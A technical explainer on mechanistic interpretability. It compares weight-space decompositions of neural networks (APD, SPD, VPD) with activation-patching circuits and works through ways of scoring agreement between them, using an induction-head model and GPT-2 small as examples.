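# Scoring agreement between parameter-space decompositions and activation-space circuits

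## What is being compared

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are matrices of numbers that turn an input into an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm the weights carry out, and they have two main ways of describing a piece of it. A parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of parts, each meant to implement one mechanism. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that accounts for the network's behaviour on a task. Researchers find circuits by intervening on activations, the intermediate values the network computes while it runs.

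Parameter-space decompositions and activation-space circuits are supposed to describe the same mechanisms, so they ought to agree where they cover the same behaviour. Some researchers already report that they do. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed weight matrices and, without training on the circuit's labels, found parts that correspond to the known steps of a much-studied circuit. That circuit lets a language model predict "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". An agreement score measures how well a set of weight groups matches a circuit, where a weight group is any part of the weights that a decomposition treats as one unit.

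### One small model, described twice

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a transformer about as small as the comparison allows, with two layers that each contain only one attention head. An attention head moves information between positions in a sequence. At each position, it uses separate weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value. The more closely one position's query matches another position's key, the more of that other position's value the head copies to the first. Each head adds its output at a position to a running total called the residual stream, which later heads read.

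Each training sequence consists of random tokens plus a marker token s, which appears once within the sequence and again at the end. The model has to output m, the token that came after the first s. At m's position, the first attention head attends to the previous token and records that it is s. At the final s, the second head attends to the position with that record and retrieves the identity of m. Interpretability researchers call this arrangement an induction head.

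The model's graph has four nodes (the input embedding, the two heads and the output) and six possible edges, since each node can feed every later one. A circuit for the task should keep four edges: input to first head, input to second head, first head to second head, and second head to output. It can omit the direct edges from the input and the first head to the output.

Christensen and Smith decomposed the weights of the same model and got a different-looking set of parts. They found one part in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices, one in each of the second layer's query and key matrices, and eleven in the second layer's value matrix. About five of those eleven are active at the position of m. They attribute the larger number of parts in that matrix to the fact that m can be any of 128 tokens, which is more information than a single direction can carry. The parts are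 active where the two-step account predicts. For example, the second layer's query part is active only on the final s.

A person who reads both inventories will say that they describe the same mechanism. But one lists sixteen pieces of matrices, the other lists four arrows, and neither includes a rule for counting matches.

### Why a weight vector has no obvious parts

A network's weights form a single vector, which can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. The same is true of a weight matrix. If $W = UV^\top$, then $W = (UM)(M^{-1}V^\top)$ for every invertible $M$ of the right size, and different choices of $M$ can split $W$ into different rank-one matrices with the same sum. Dividing a network into neurons, heads or layers doesn't reliably separate its computations, because a neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations, and one computation may spread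 over several heads. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate and still fail to show its structure.

A decomposition needs a further criterion to choose among the possible ways of splitting the weights. All the methods rely on the fact that a network does not need all its weights on every input. If the activation on an input is zero along the directions that some weights read from, those weights have no effect on that input. Weights that matter on the same inputs are candidates for one mechanism. The methods differ in whether they use curvature, attribution or ablation to detect that a weight matters.

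### Parts from curvature

Curvature is how fast the loss, or the output, changes when the weights move in a given direction. At the end of training the slope of the loss is close to zero, so a small change $\delta$ to the weights alters the loss by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The loss therefore rises most when the weights move along eigenvectors of $H$ with large eigenvalues, and barely changes along those with eigenvalues near zero. The Fisher information matrix, which averages products of gradients of the model's log-probabilities, similarly measures how much the output changes.

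Neither the Hessian nor the Fisher matrix fits in memory for any but small models. A network with 28 million weights has a Hessian with nearly 800 trillion entries. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, K-FAC uses the covariance matrix $A$ of the input activations and the covariance matrix $G$ of the loss gradients at the output. The Fisher matrix is then approximately the Kronecker product $G \otimes A$. If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, then the matrix $u_i v_j^\top$ is a direction in weight space with curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The original weight matrix is a weighted sum of all such matrices.

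A memorised training example produces sharp curvature in its own direction, so the directions behind memorisation are flat when curvature is averaged over a dataset. Directions that many inputs share keep a steady, moderate curvature. When Merullo and colleagues removed the flat directions, the model reproduced less of its training data, but it also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Average curvature therefore ranks weight directions by how widely the network uses them, so a narrow task's mechanism may not be among the high-curvature directions.

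Measuring curvature one example at a time avoids this. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, cite earlier work by Matena and Raffel that extracts principal directions from per-example Fisher matrices. Their own method, L3D, also works one example at a time but doesn't use second derivatives. For each input, they draw a second input at random, measure the divergence between the two outputs, and take the gradient of that divergence with respect to the weights. They then learn a set of low-rank weight directions such that each gradient can be reconstructed from a small subset of them, which varies from gradient to gradient.

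L3D's directions reconstruct gradients and do not add up to the weights. They have no natural length or preferred sign, since a direction and its negative work equally well. One can perturb the model along a direction and see which outputs change, but removing a direction has no fixed meaning, which matters a lot for scoring.

### Parts from attribution and ablation

Braun and colleagues set out three conditions that parts must meet to count as mechanisms. The parts must sum to the original weights, the network must need as few of them as possible on any input, and each must be simple, which in practice means low rank and few layers. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with a set of candidate parts, each as large as the whole network. For every input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then keeps the top $k$ parts,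 runs the network on their sum, and adjusts the parts until the output matches the original network's. Extra penalties enforce the sum and simplicity conditions.

The same group soon replaced APD with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list three problems with APD: it needs memory for many copies of the model, it works only if $k$ is chosen about right, and its gradient attributions are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a part. SPD removes the part instead of estimating the effect from gradients.

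Its unit is the subcomponent, a rank-one piece $u_c v_c^\top$ of a single weight matrix. The read direction $v_c$ picks out the input the piece responds to, and the write direction $u_c$ is what it adds to the output. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns. For each subcomponent on each input, a small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance $g_c$, a value from 0 to 1 that says how far one can remove the subcomponent without changing the output: at 0 it can go entirely, at 1 it has to stay. Training then tests the prediction. SPD replaces each weight matrix by

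$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

with each $r_c$ drawn at random between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A second penalty pushes every $g_c$ towards zero, so the auxiliary network has to declare as much as possible removable and then live with the result.

The random draws require that the unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either alone does harm. A test that only deletes all the unimportant pieces at once would therefore accept both as unimportant. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more drastic case, in which each training example has its own weight vector, tuned to give the right output on that example alone, and all the other vectors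 are called unimportant there. This reconstructs the model perfectly on its training data, but it is only a lookup table and reveals nothing about the model's mechanisms. The reconstruction fails once the random draws restore some of the "unimportant" vectors.

Random draws seldom hit the worst combination, so the 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for it by gradient ascent. VPD also penalizes subcomponents that are important too often, which discourages one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 used at each position in a text.

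A subcomponent belongs to one matrix, but a mechanism usually spans several, so in principle a further step clusters subcomponents into full components. VPD's clustering step looks for subcomponents that are important at the same sequence position. In an induction head, the query subcomponent acts at the final s and the key subcomponent at m, so the algorithm cannot group them, a limitation Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone comparing VPD output with a circuit will therefore mostly be working with single subcomponents.

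### Circuits from activations

Activation-space circuits are built from units that exist before the analysis starts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines the graph in the usual way for a transformer. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs (the feed-forward blocks between attention layers), and an edge from $u$ to $v$ means that the output of $u$ forms part of the input of $v$. With these nodes, GPT-2 small, the usual test case, has 32,491 edges. Finer nodes, such as single neurons, are also possible.

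A circuit also needs a task, which consists of a metric and pairs of inputs. Each pair has a clean input and a corrupted input, which follow the same pattern but have different correct answers. For example, the clean input could be "The keys on the cabinet", which should be followed by "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "is". The metric could be the difference between the probabilities of the two verbs. Activation patching runs the model on the clean input but replaces the activation on one edge with the activation from the corrupted run. If the metric changes by more than some threshold, the edge is included in the circuit.

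Swapping 32,491 edges one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all the swaps together from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of an edge is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. This goes wrong where the loss happens to be flat at the clean input but not a little further along, so Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one.

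Researchers test a finished circuit for faithfulness, which is how well the network keeps its behaviour on the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. (To ablate a weight group or an activation is to remove or replace it to see what changes.) Hanna and colleagues feed corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit and normalise the result so that the full model scores 1 and the fully corrupted model scores 0. They look for circuits that recover at least 85 percent of the performance with 1 to 2 percent of the edges. The papers on APD and SPD use "faithfulness" differently, to mean that the parts sum to the weights.

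### Four mismatches

A decomposition is global, while a circuit is specific to a task. SPD and VPD train on the model's whole range of inputs and test whether the output is unchanged, not whether it is correct. Circuit analysis starts from a chosen behaviour. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) identifies this as the main limit of behaviour-first work, which is powerful when the target is known in advance but doesn't explain what else the model contains. Comparing the two requires picking out the weight groups that serve the task, many of which also serve other purposes. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) narrow the decomposition to a chosen set of inputs. For two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", they found 77 subcomponents, 32 of which appeared to serve both.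 Their version still uses no metric, so it also returns whatever the model computes on those prompts besides the answer.

A subcomponent is a direction in weight space that can vary continuously, while an edge is either in the circuit or not. Two subcomponents can therefore have a similarity of 0.9 or 0.3, and one subcomponent can have a fifth of its norm in one head and the rest in another. Edges also don't have weights of their own. In the two-layer model, the edge from the first head to the second depends on the value matrix that writes the record "follows an s" and on the key matrix that reads it, but each matrix also serves other edges.

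The two sides also ablate differently. Patching only detects what differs between the clean and the corrupted input. Take the two-layer model again, with a corrupted sequence that changes only the token m. At that position the first head reads the same s in both runs and writes the same record, so $z'_u - z_u$ is about zero there and the edge from the first head to the second gets almost no credit for carrying the record. But the second head could not find m without the record, and SPD gives the weights that write it a causal importance of 1. If the corrupted sequence moved the first s instead, patching would detect the edge. The agreement score therefore changes with the choice of corrupted input, even though the decomposition stays the same.

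Deleting $u_c v_c^\top$ from a weight matrix has the same effect as setting the scalar $v_c^\top x$ to zero, so deletion implicitly uses zero as the baseline, the value that replaces an ablated activation. Bushnaq and colleagues, in the VPD paper, count it as an advantage that working on weights avoids the choice of a baseline, which is therefore only partly true. Circuit researchers tend to avoid zero because it can push a network into states that don't occur in normal use. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also splits weight matrices into rank-one pieces, but it replaces the ablated pieces with their mean activation and repeats part of the evaluation with zeros to check whether the choice matters.

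The comparison also depends on how much is removed at a time. The VPD paper reports a search for the subcomponents behind the prediction of "her" in the prompt "The princess lost her crown". When the chosen set only had to work with everything else scaled down to its causal importance, six subcomponents were enough, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, against 0.586 in the full model. When an adversary could switch the rest partly back on, the probability for those six fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for the adversary from the start kept 150 subcomponents. Standard circuit discovery never uses such an adversary, so its circuits can be expected to look more like the set of six than the set of 150. The choice between these sets will probably affect the agreement score more than any refinement of the scoring formula.

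Finally, neither the decomposition nor the circuit is ground truth. VPD holds up reasonably well against 20 steps of adversarial search but breaks down by 160, so some of the pieces it labels unimportant do matter. Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone don't determine the choice of parts, and use activations to settle it. For circuits, patching scores each edge separately and can misjudge edges that act together, and edge attribution patching only approximates those scores. Hanna and colleagues found circuits that shared most of their nodes with a reference circuit but still failed to reproduce the model's behaviour. Even for the two-layer model, whose expected answer is well known, Christensen and Smith say that their evidence comes largely from ablations and that ground truth is hard to establish.

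### What agreement would show

Comparing two imperfect descriptions is useful because they go wrong in different ways. Patching depends on the choice of corrupted inputs and a metric, while SPD depends on how well an auxiliary network has learned to predict what can be removed. Suppose each method wrongly assigns one weight group in ten to a mechanism. If the mistakes are independent, both methods will wrongly assign the same group about one time in a hundred, so a group identified by both deserves much more trust than a group identified by only one. If the mistakes have a common cause, that rate can be as high as one in ten, in which case the second method adds no evidence.

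A decomposition and a circuit can agree because the methods that produced them share a weakness. APD and edge attribution patching both rely on gradients, and both can miss a contribution where a gradient is flat, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between SPD and actual patching. A decomposition built around activation features, like that of Cao and colleagues, is by design less independent of activation-space methods. Redundancy, where a network carries out one task through several mechanisms that would each be enough, is harder to design around. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a decomposition can then reproduce the output from only some of the mechanisms and lose the rest. Patching one edge at a time can also miss a mechanism when a backup compensates for it, so the two methods could agree closely on the same incomplete answer.

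A high score can therefore be evidence that a mechanism is real, and stronger evidence the more independent the two methods were, but it cannot show that both descriptions are correct. A low score is harder to interpret, because any of the four mismatches can produce one even when both descriptions are correct.

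## Translating circuit edges into weights

In GPT-2 small's circuit for the "Mary and John" task, one edge runs from head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) to the value input of head 7.9. A decomposition of the same model contains pieces of weight matrices rather than edges, so comparing the two requires first deciding which weights the edge stands for.

### Why an edge owns no weights

The residual stream at the input of a layer is a sum, $x = \sum_c o_c$, where $c$ runs over the embedding and every earlier head and MLP. Head $A$ contributes $o_A = W_O^A h_A$. Here $h_A$ is the mix of value vectors that the head has gathered from other positions, and $W_O^A$ is its output matrix. A later head $B$ then computes its values as

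$$W_V^B x = W_V^B W_O^A h_A + \sum_{c \neq A} W_V^B o_c .$$

The first term is the edge from $A$ to $B$'s value input, and its weights are the product $W_V^B W_O^A$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls such products virtual weights. For an edge into $B$'s query or key input, $W_Q^B$ or $W_K^B$ replaces $W_V^B$. The usual count of 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small treats the query, key and value inputs separately, and 31,320 of those edges end at one of these inputs.

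Both factors are also part of other edges. The output matrix of head 3.0 is part of 298 edges, one for each later input that could read the head's output. The value matrix of head 7.9 is part of 92. Zeroing either matrix to remove one edge would also remove all the other edges that use it.

Patching avoids this because it leaves the weights unchanged. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines ablating an edge as replacing one input of one component with another value, while everything else that reads from the same source still gets the original. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) likewise freeze the model's weights and train a mask for each edge. Keeping only 1 percent of the edges therefore does not reduce the model to 1 percent of its weights.

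In general, no weight edit can reproduce the patch exactly, so every translation from edges to weights loses something. The edit would need a change $D$ to $W_V^B$ such that $D o_A = -W_V^B o_A$ for every output $A$ can produce, and $D o_c = 0$ for every other component $c$. This is possible only if the directions $A$ writes are linearly independent of the directions all other components write. GPT-2 small has 144 heads of width 64, which together write 9,216 directions into a residual stream with 768 dimensions. The first layer's twelve heads are enough to fill it, even without the embeddings and MLPs. Heads don't use all 64 of their directions equally, so the overlap in practice is smaller than these counts suggest.

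### Whole matrices and head slices

The crudest translation maps the edge to the two full matrices it passes through, with all their heads:

$$(A \to B) \;\mapsto\; \{\,W_O \text{ of } A\text{'s layer},\; W_V \text{ of } B\text{'s layer}\,\}.$$

Mapping each edge to the whole weight matrices it touches takes almost no computation. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing knowledge in language models, works at about this level. Its nodes are whole attention projections and MLPs, and it uses the top-ranked edges between them as the unit for editing. This translation is close to useless for scoring agreement. GPT-2 small has 48 attention and MLP matrices (with query, key and value stored as one), and a circuit of several hundred edges will probably touch most of them, so almost any set of weight groups would look like a match.

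A finer version keeps only the slices that belong to the two heads, $\{W_O^A, W_V^B\}$. The heads of a layer are stacked in one matrix, so $W_V^B$ is a block of rows and $W_O^A$ a block of columns. A subcomponent $u_c v_c^\top$ of the query, key or value matrix has one read direction for all heads, while its write direction splits into one piece $u_c^B$ per head. The share of the subcomponent that lies in head $B$ is

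$$s_c^B = \frac{\lVert u_c^B \rVert^2}{\lVert u_c \rVert^2}.$$

In the output matrix, the read direction splits instead, so $v_c$ replaces $u_c$. The shares sum to one if they use squared norms. The calculation needs no data and takes seconds.

Bushnaq and colleagues plotted these norms for one layer's query and key matrices in the VPD model and found no subcomponent located in a single head. One query subcomponent, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", has most of its norm in head 3, some in head 5 and very little elsewhere. Another, active on nearly every token, has its largest norm in head 1 but substantial norm in other heads too. When they ablated it, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them, so the subcomponent's weights outside head 1 also affected attention.

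They call the norms alone weak evidence, with good reason. Multiplying $W_Q^B$ by 10 and dividing $W_K^B$ by 10 leaves the head's attention scores unchanged but increases the squared norm of each of its query subcomponents a hundredfold. One repair is to replace $\lVert u_c^B\rVert$ with $\lVert W_K^{B\top} u_c^B\rVert$, which measures how far the subcomponent can move the scores and doesn't change under such rescaling. For a value subcomponent, the corresponding measure is $\lVert W_O^B u_c^B\rVert$.

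Slices also don't record which components are connected. If $A$ feeds $B$ in one circuit and $C$ in another, $A$'s slice is the same in both, so comparing slices mostly compares lists of heads. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a method for making a model refuse selected requests, also omits this information in order to get an exact mapping. It scores only edges that start at an MLP's output matrix, treats each channel of that matrix as one component, and maps it to one column. The resulting parameter mask excludes attention heads and doesn't show where each edge leads.

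### The directions an edge uses

To keep the wiring, one can ask which directions in the stream the two heads actually share. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

$$W_V^B W_O^A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i q_i^\top .$$

Head $A$ writes the stream direction $W_O^A q_i$ for piece $i$, and head $B$ reads along $W_V^{B\top} p_i$. The directions from the first few pieces span a small write subspace and a small read subspace. A weight group matches the edge to the extent that its own directions lie in these subspaces. Each edge between two heads requires one SVD of a 64 by 64 matrix.

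Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested whether weights alone can reveal known edges in this way. They used the composition score of Elhage and colleagues,

$$\mathrm{CS}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert W_B W_A \rVert_F}{\lVert W_A \rVert_F\,\lVert W_B \rVert_F},$$

where $W_A$ is the earlier head's combined output-value matrix, $W_B$ is the matrix with which the later head reads, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For whole heads in GPT-2 small the score was mostly noise. Pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. Once they split the earlier head by SVD, single pieces stood out. One piece of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces in its link to head 9.9, which copies the name to the output. Deleting the best-scoring piece of a head generally weakened the later head's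 preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 percent, though for head 7.3 the effect was slight. An edge can evidently run through one or two of a head's 64 dimensions, and a score for the whole head drowns that signal.

The subspace translation uses only the weights, not the task's inputs, so it can miss edges that the circuit contains. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found such narrow channels into query and value inputs but not into key inputs, and the central edge of an induction circuit runs into a key input. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a similar gap on the "Mary and John" task. The output weights of heads that detect a repeated name overlap little with the key weights of heads that suppress it, so those links don't appear in the paper's wiring diagram. The translation can also add an edge that the circuit lacks,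 when two subspaces overlap heavily but never carry a signal on the same input.

### Pairs of subcomponents

Each subcomponent has a read direction and a write direction, so the product behind an edge can be expanded term by term. The simplest case is a single attention head, whose attention scores depend on the query and key weights only through their product, a matrix whose rank is at most the head's width (*SVD-Attention*, 2026). There is some reason to expect meaningful directions in that product. Franco and Crovella (2024) show in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that, among rank-one matrices of fixed norm, the one that gives two vectors the highest score is built from those two vectors. A head that attends to particular content should therefore end up with weights aligned to that content. They note an exception for heads that check whether two tokens are identical,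 because that test doesn't rely on a few fixed directions.

Write head $B$'s matrices as sums of subcomponents, $W_Q^B = \sum_c u_{Q,c}^B v_{Q,c}^\top$ and $W_K^B = \sum_{c'} u_{K,c'}^B v_{K,c'}^\top$. The score that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is then

$$x_t^\top W_Q^{B\top} W_K^B x_s = \sum_{c,c'} (v_{Q,c}^\top x_t)\,\big(u_{Q,c}^{B\top} u_{K,c'}^B\big)\,(v_{K,c'}^\top x_s).$$

The outer factors measure how strongly each subcomponent responds to its token, and the middle factor depends only on the weights. Many models rotate queries and keys according to the distance $\tau$ between them, which inserts a rotation matrix $R_\tau$ between the two $u$ vectors.

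Bushnaq and colleagues derive two measures from this sum. Static interaction strength is the middle factor with three corrections. They multiply it by the lengths of both read directions, because length can move freely between $u$ and $v$. They set the sign so that a positive value means more attention on tokens where both subcomponents matter. They also standardise within each head, since each head turns its own scores into attention weights. Data-dependent interaction strength is the entire term for one pair of subcomponents at one pair of positions, and these terms add up exactly to the attention score.

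The query subcomponent for verbs like "is" shows why both are needed. It responds strongly to "is" in both "she is" and "there is", but it has causal importance mainly in phrases like "there is". Its static interaction is strongest with two key subcomponents, one for the word "it" and one for words such as "there" and "it" that tend to come before these verbs. Its response has little effect unless a key subcomponent it interacts with is active earlier in the text.

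A query-key pair still sits inside one head. An edge between heads appears when $A$'s contribution $o_A$ takes the place of $x_s$. With $W_O^A = \sum_a u_{O,a} v_{O,a}^{A\top}$, head $B$'s key receives

$$W_K^B o_A = \sum_{a,b} u_{K,b}^B \,\big(v_{K,b}^\top u_{O,a}\big)\,\big(v_{O,a}^{A\top} h_A\big).$$

The static part is now the dot product between what subcomponent $a$ writes and what subcomponent $b$ reads. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) gives the same form for transcoders, which are wide, sparse layers trained to imitate an MLP. The link between two transcoder features is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed dot product.

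The sum also connects directly to circuit discovery. With primes again marking the corrupted run, and with $\nabla_k L$ as the gradient with respect to $B$'s key vector, the edge attribution patching score becomes

$$(o'_A - o_A)^\top W_K^{B\top} \nabla_k L = \sum_{a,b} \big(v_{O,a}^{A\top}(h'_A - h_A)\big)\,\big(u_{O,a}^\top v_{K,b}\big)\,\big(u_{K,b}^{B\top}\nabla_k L\big).$$

If we ignore normalisation, the circuit's edge score is exactly the sum of contributions from pairs of subcomponents. Of the four translations, only this sum expresses a decomposition and a circuit in the same units.

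This translation produces many terms, and they can cancel. The layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, which makes 720 pairs in every head before any link to another layer. Because the terms have signs, a pair worth +5 and another worth −4 can make up an edge worth 1, and one pair's share of the total can exceed 100 percent. Reporting sums of absolute values alongside the signed sums shows how much cancellation there is. If a method splits one subcomponent into two copies of half the size, the number of pairs involving it doubles but the sums stay the same, so a score should use sums rather than counts.

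The expansion also requires parts that add up to the weights. SPD's and VPD's parts do, counting the small remainder that VPD keeps for each matrix. APD's parts do too, though each spans many matrices. If APD has put a mechanism into a single part, most of the edge should come from terms in which that part supplies both factors. L3D's directions don't sum to the weights, so only slices and subspaces can be used with them.

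### From weight groups back to a graph

The reverse translation starts from subcomponents and asks which edges they imply. Bushnaq and colleagues draw a graph whose nodes are subcomponents, with activation $a_c = v_c^\top x$, and weight the arrow from $c'$ to $c$ by

$$\mathrm{attr}(c' \to c) = \Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'} .$$

The star means that gradients do not flow through any other subcomponent, so the arrow measures a direct effect. Multiplying by the causal importance $g_{c'}$ drops sources that the model could do without on that input. The method then sums the arrows across inputs and divides by the source's total causal importance and the target's typical activation, since otherwise some subcomponents would dominate merely because they are common or large.

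This graph has finer nodes than a circuit of heads and MLPs, so one has to collapse it. Arrows from query, key or value subcomponents to the same layer's output subcomponents become internal to the attention nodes, and arrows between the two matrices of an MLP become internal to the MLP node. Only arrows between different nodes remain as edges. A subcomponent that spans several heads contributes to each head according to its slice in that head.

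The six-subcomponent account of "The princess lost her crown" shows how much this compresses. Four subcomponents form a path from the word "princess" through both matrices of the first MLP, then through a value and an output matrix in the last attention layer. The other two take "lost" through the third MLP. Collapsing them, with the attention layer treated as one node, gives five edges: input to first MLP, first MLP to last attention layer, last attention layer to output, input to third MLP, and third MLP to output.

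None of the six belongs to a query or key matrix. The heads involved still attend, because, as Christensen and Smith point out, when no query or key subcomponent is active, all scores are zero and attention spreads evenly over the available positions. A reader of the collapsed graph would see an edge through the last attention layer but could not tell that the account does not specify its routing.

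A quantitative comparison is safer if it keeps the pairs and restricts the sum to those in which both members belong to the chosen set $S$. Let $E(A \to B)$ be the edge's full attribution and $E_S(A \to B)$ the restricted sum. The ratio $E_S/E$ measures how much of the edge's attribution comes from pairs within $S$. One can also compute it for edges outside the circuit, where either the ratio should be irrelevant to the task or the full edge should be weak.

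### MLPs, biases, embeddings and normalisation

An edge into an MLP works like an edge into a head, with the MLP's first matrix in place of $W_V^B$. An edge out of an MLP uses the write directions of its second matrix. Translation is difficult only if the circuit has nodes inside the MLP, because a layer of nonlinear neurons separates the two matrices. As Dunefsky and colleagues explain, the derivative through those neurons changes with the input, so no fixed matrix product links the MLP's input to its output. A transcoder restores a fixed product, but the edge then describes the transcoder's weights, not the model's.

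Bushnaq and colleagues instead measure how much two subcomponents of the first matrix connect to the same neurons and activate on the same tokens. They argue that unrelated mechanisms should interact little there, since training penalises interference between them. Yan and colleagues extracted sparse factors whose contributions after the nonlinearity were nearly uncorrelated, apart from a small tail, while units before it interacted more broadly. So a pairwise account is easier to defend for an MLP's outputs than for its inputs.

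Biases are constants that a layer adds to its output. With biases, an attention score becomes

$$(W_Q x_t + b_Q)^\top (W_K x_s + b_K).$$

In models without rotated keys, such as GPT-2, the terms containing $b_K$ are the same for every position $s$, so they cancel when the head turns scores into attention weights. The term $b_Q^\top W_K x_s$ remains, and $b_Q$ can be treated as an extra query subcomponent that is always active. Without $b_Q$, some key subcomponents would seem to have no query subcomponent to interact with. The value bias adds the same vector on every input because attention weights sum to one. It therefore cancels in $o'_A - o_A$, and edge attribution assigns it no effect. Ablating to zero, however, removes it.

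Decompositions often don't decompose the embeddings. An edge from the input then has a subcomponent only at its receiving end, so the natural choice for the other end is a token, and the connection is measured by the dot product of the token's embedding with the subcomponent's read direction. Dunefsky and colleagues compute this kind of dot product for the whole vocabulary at once. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP, the top tokens were endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames. If the model adds position vectors to its token embeddings, the input node should be split into a token node and a position node, since a head that attends to the previous token needs position and hardly any word content. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also includes the input embedding among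 the components whose outputs sum to the residual stream.

Normalisation rescales the stream before each layer reads it. Its learned gain is a fixed factor for each coordinate and can be multiplied into the next matrix. This changes the read directions, so it has to happen before taking their dot products with a write direction. The overall scale depends on the entire stream and is usually held at its value from the clean run, which keeps all the sums above exact for that run. Real patching changes the scale, so holding it fixed can give the wrong estimate of the effect of removing a source that writes a large share of the stream.

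### The induction circuit worked through

Christensen and Smith's two-layer model avoids most of these complications because it has no MLPs or normalisation. Its residual stream has 16 dimensions. They report subcomponents only for the query, key and value matrices, with one each in Q0, K0, V0, Q1 and K1, and eleven in V1. The pair translation assigns them to the circuit's four edges as follows.

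| Edge in the circuit | Weights at its start | Weights at its end | Expected terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first head | embeddings | Q0, K0, V0 | 3 |
| Input to second head | embeddings | Q1, eleven in V1 | 12 |
| First head to second head | V0 | K1 | 1 |
| Second head to output | eleven in V1 | output layer | 11 |

The central edge comes down to a single pair. Let $O_0$ be whatever fixed map carries the first head's values into the stream. The strength of the edge at the position of m is then

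$$\big(v_{K1}^\top O_0\, u_{V0}\big)\;\alpha\;\big(v_{V0}^\top x_{s}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention that m pays to the first s. The first head could also feed Q1 or any of the eleven subcomponents in V1, which makes thirteen possible pairs in total. The two-step account predicts that the pair of V0 and K1 dominates the other twelve on the task, and a comparison could check that with thirteen numbers.

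The coarser translations can't be used to test agreement here. With one head per layer, slices are the same as whole matrices, and the circuit's four edges together touch all six matrices. Any set of weight groups, even a random one, would therefore lie entirely inside the translated circuit. Translating to slices also hides the circuit's omission of the edge from the first head to the output, since V0 is already included because of K1.

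Christensen and Smith judged the recovery by how many subcomponents they found and where these were active, and they call their evaluation qualitative. K1 and V0 are active only where the two-step account requires them, at m and at the first s, but K0 is also active on about 18 percent of random tokens. They found that K0 aligns each token with the position after it. When they removed position information from m's query, m's attention to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.09. The edge from the input to the first head therefore depends on the position vectors, and a corrupted input that changes only tokens would give the positional part of that edge no credit.

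The decomposed model reproduces the original's output almost exactly, with an error of about 0.0001, and its second-layer attention is nearly identical, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.002, where zero would mean identical patterns. The first-layer attention matches less well, with a divergence of 0.385. This mismatch may be harmless. Training and decomposition counted only the prediction at the final token, and the first head's pattern matters for that prediction only at m. Q0 is inactive at all other positions, so the decomposed head attends evenly there. But the divergence is an average, so it doesn't show whether the mismatch is at m or at unimportant positions. Until someone settles this by computing the divergence at m alone, the claim that the edge from the input to the first head matches is weaker than the same claim about the second layer.

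### Sparse factors as circuit units

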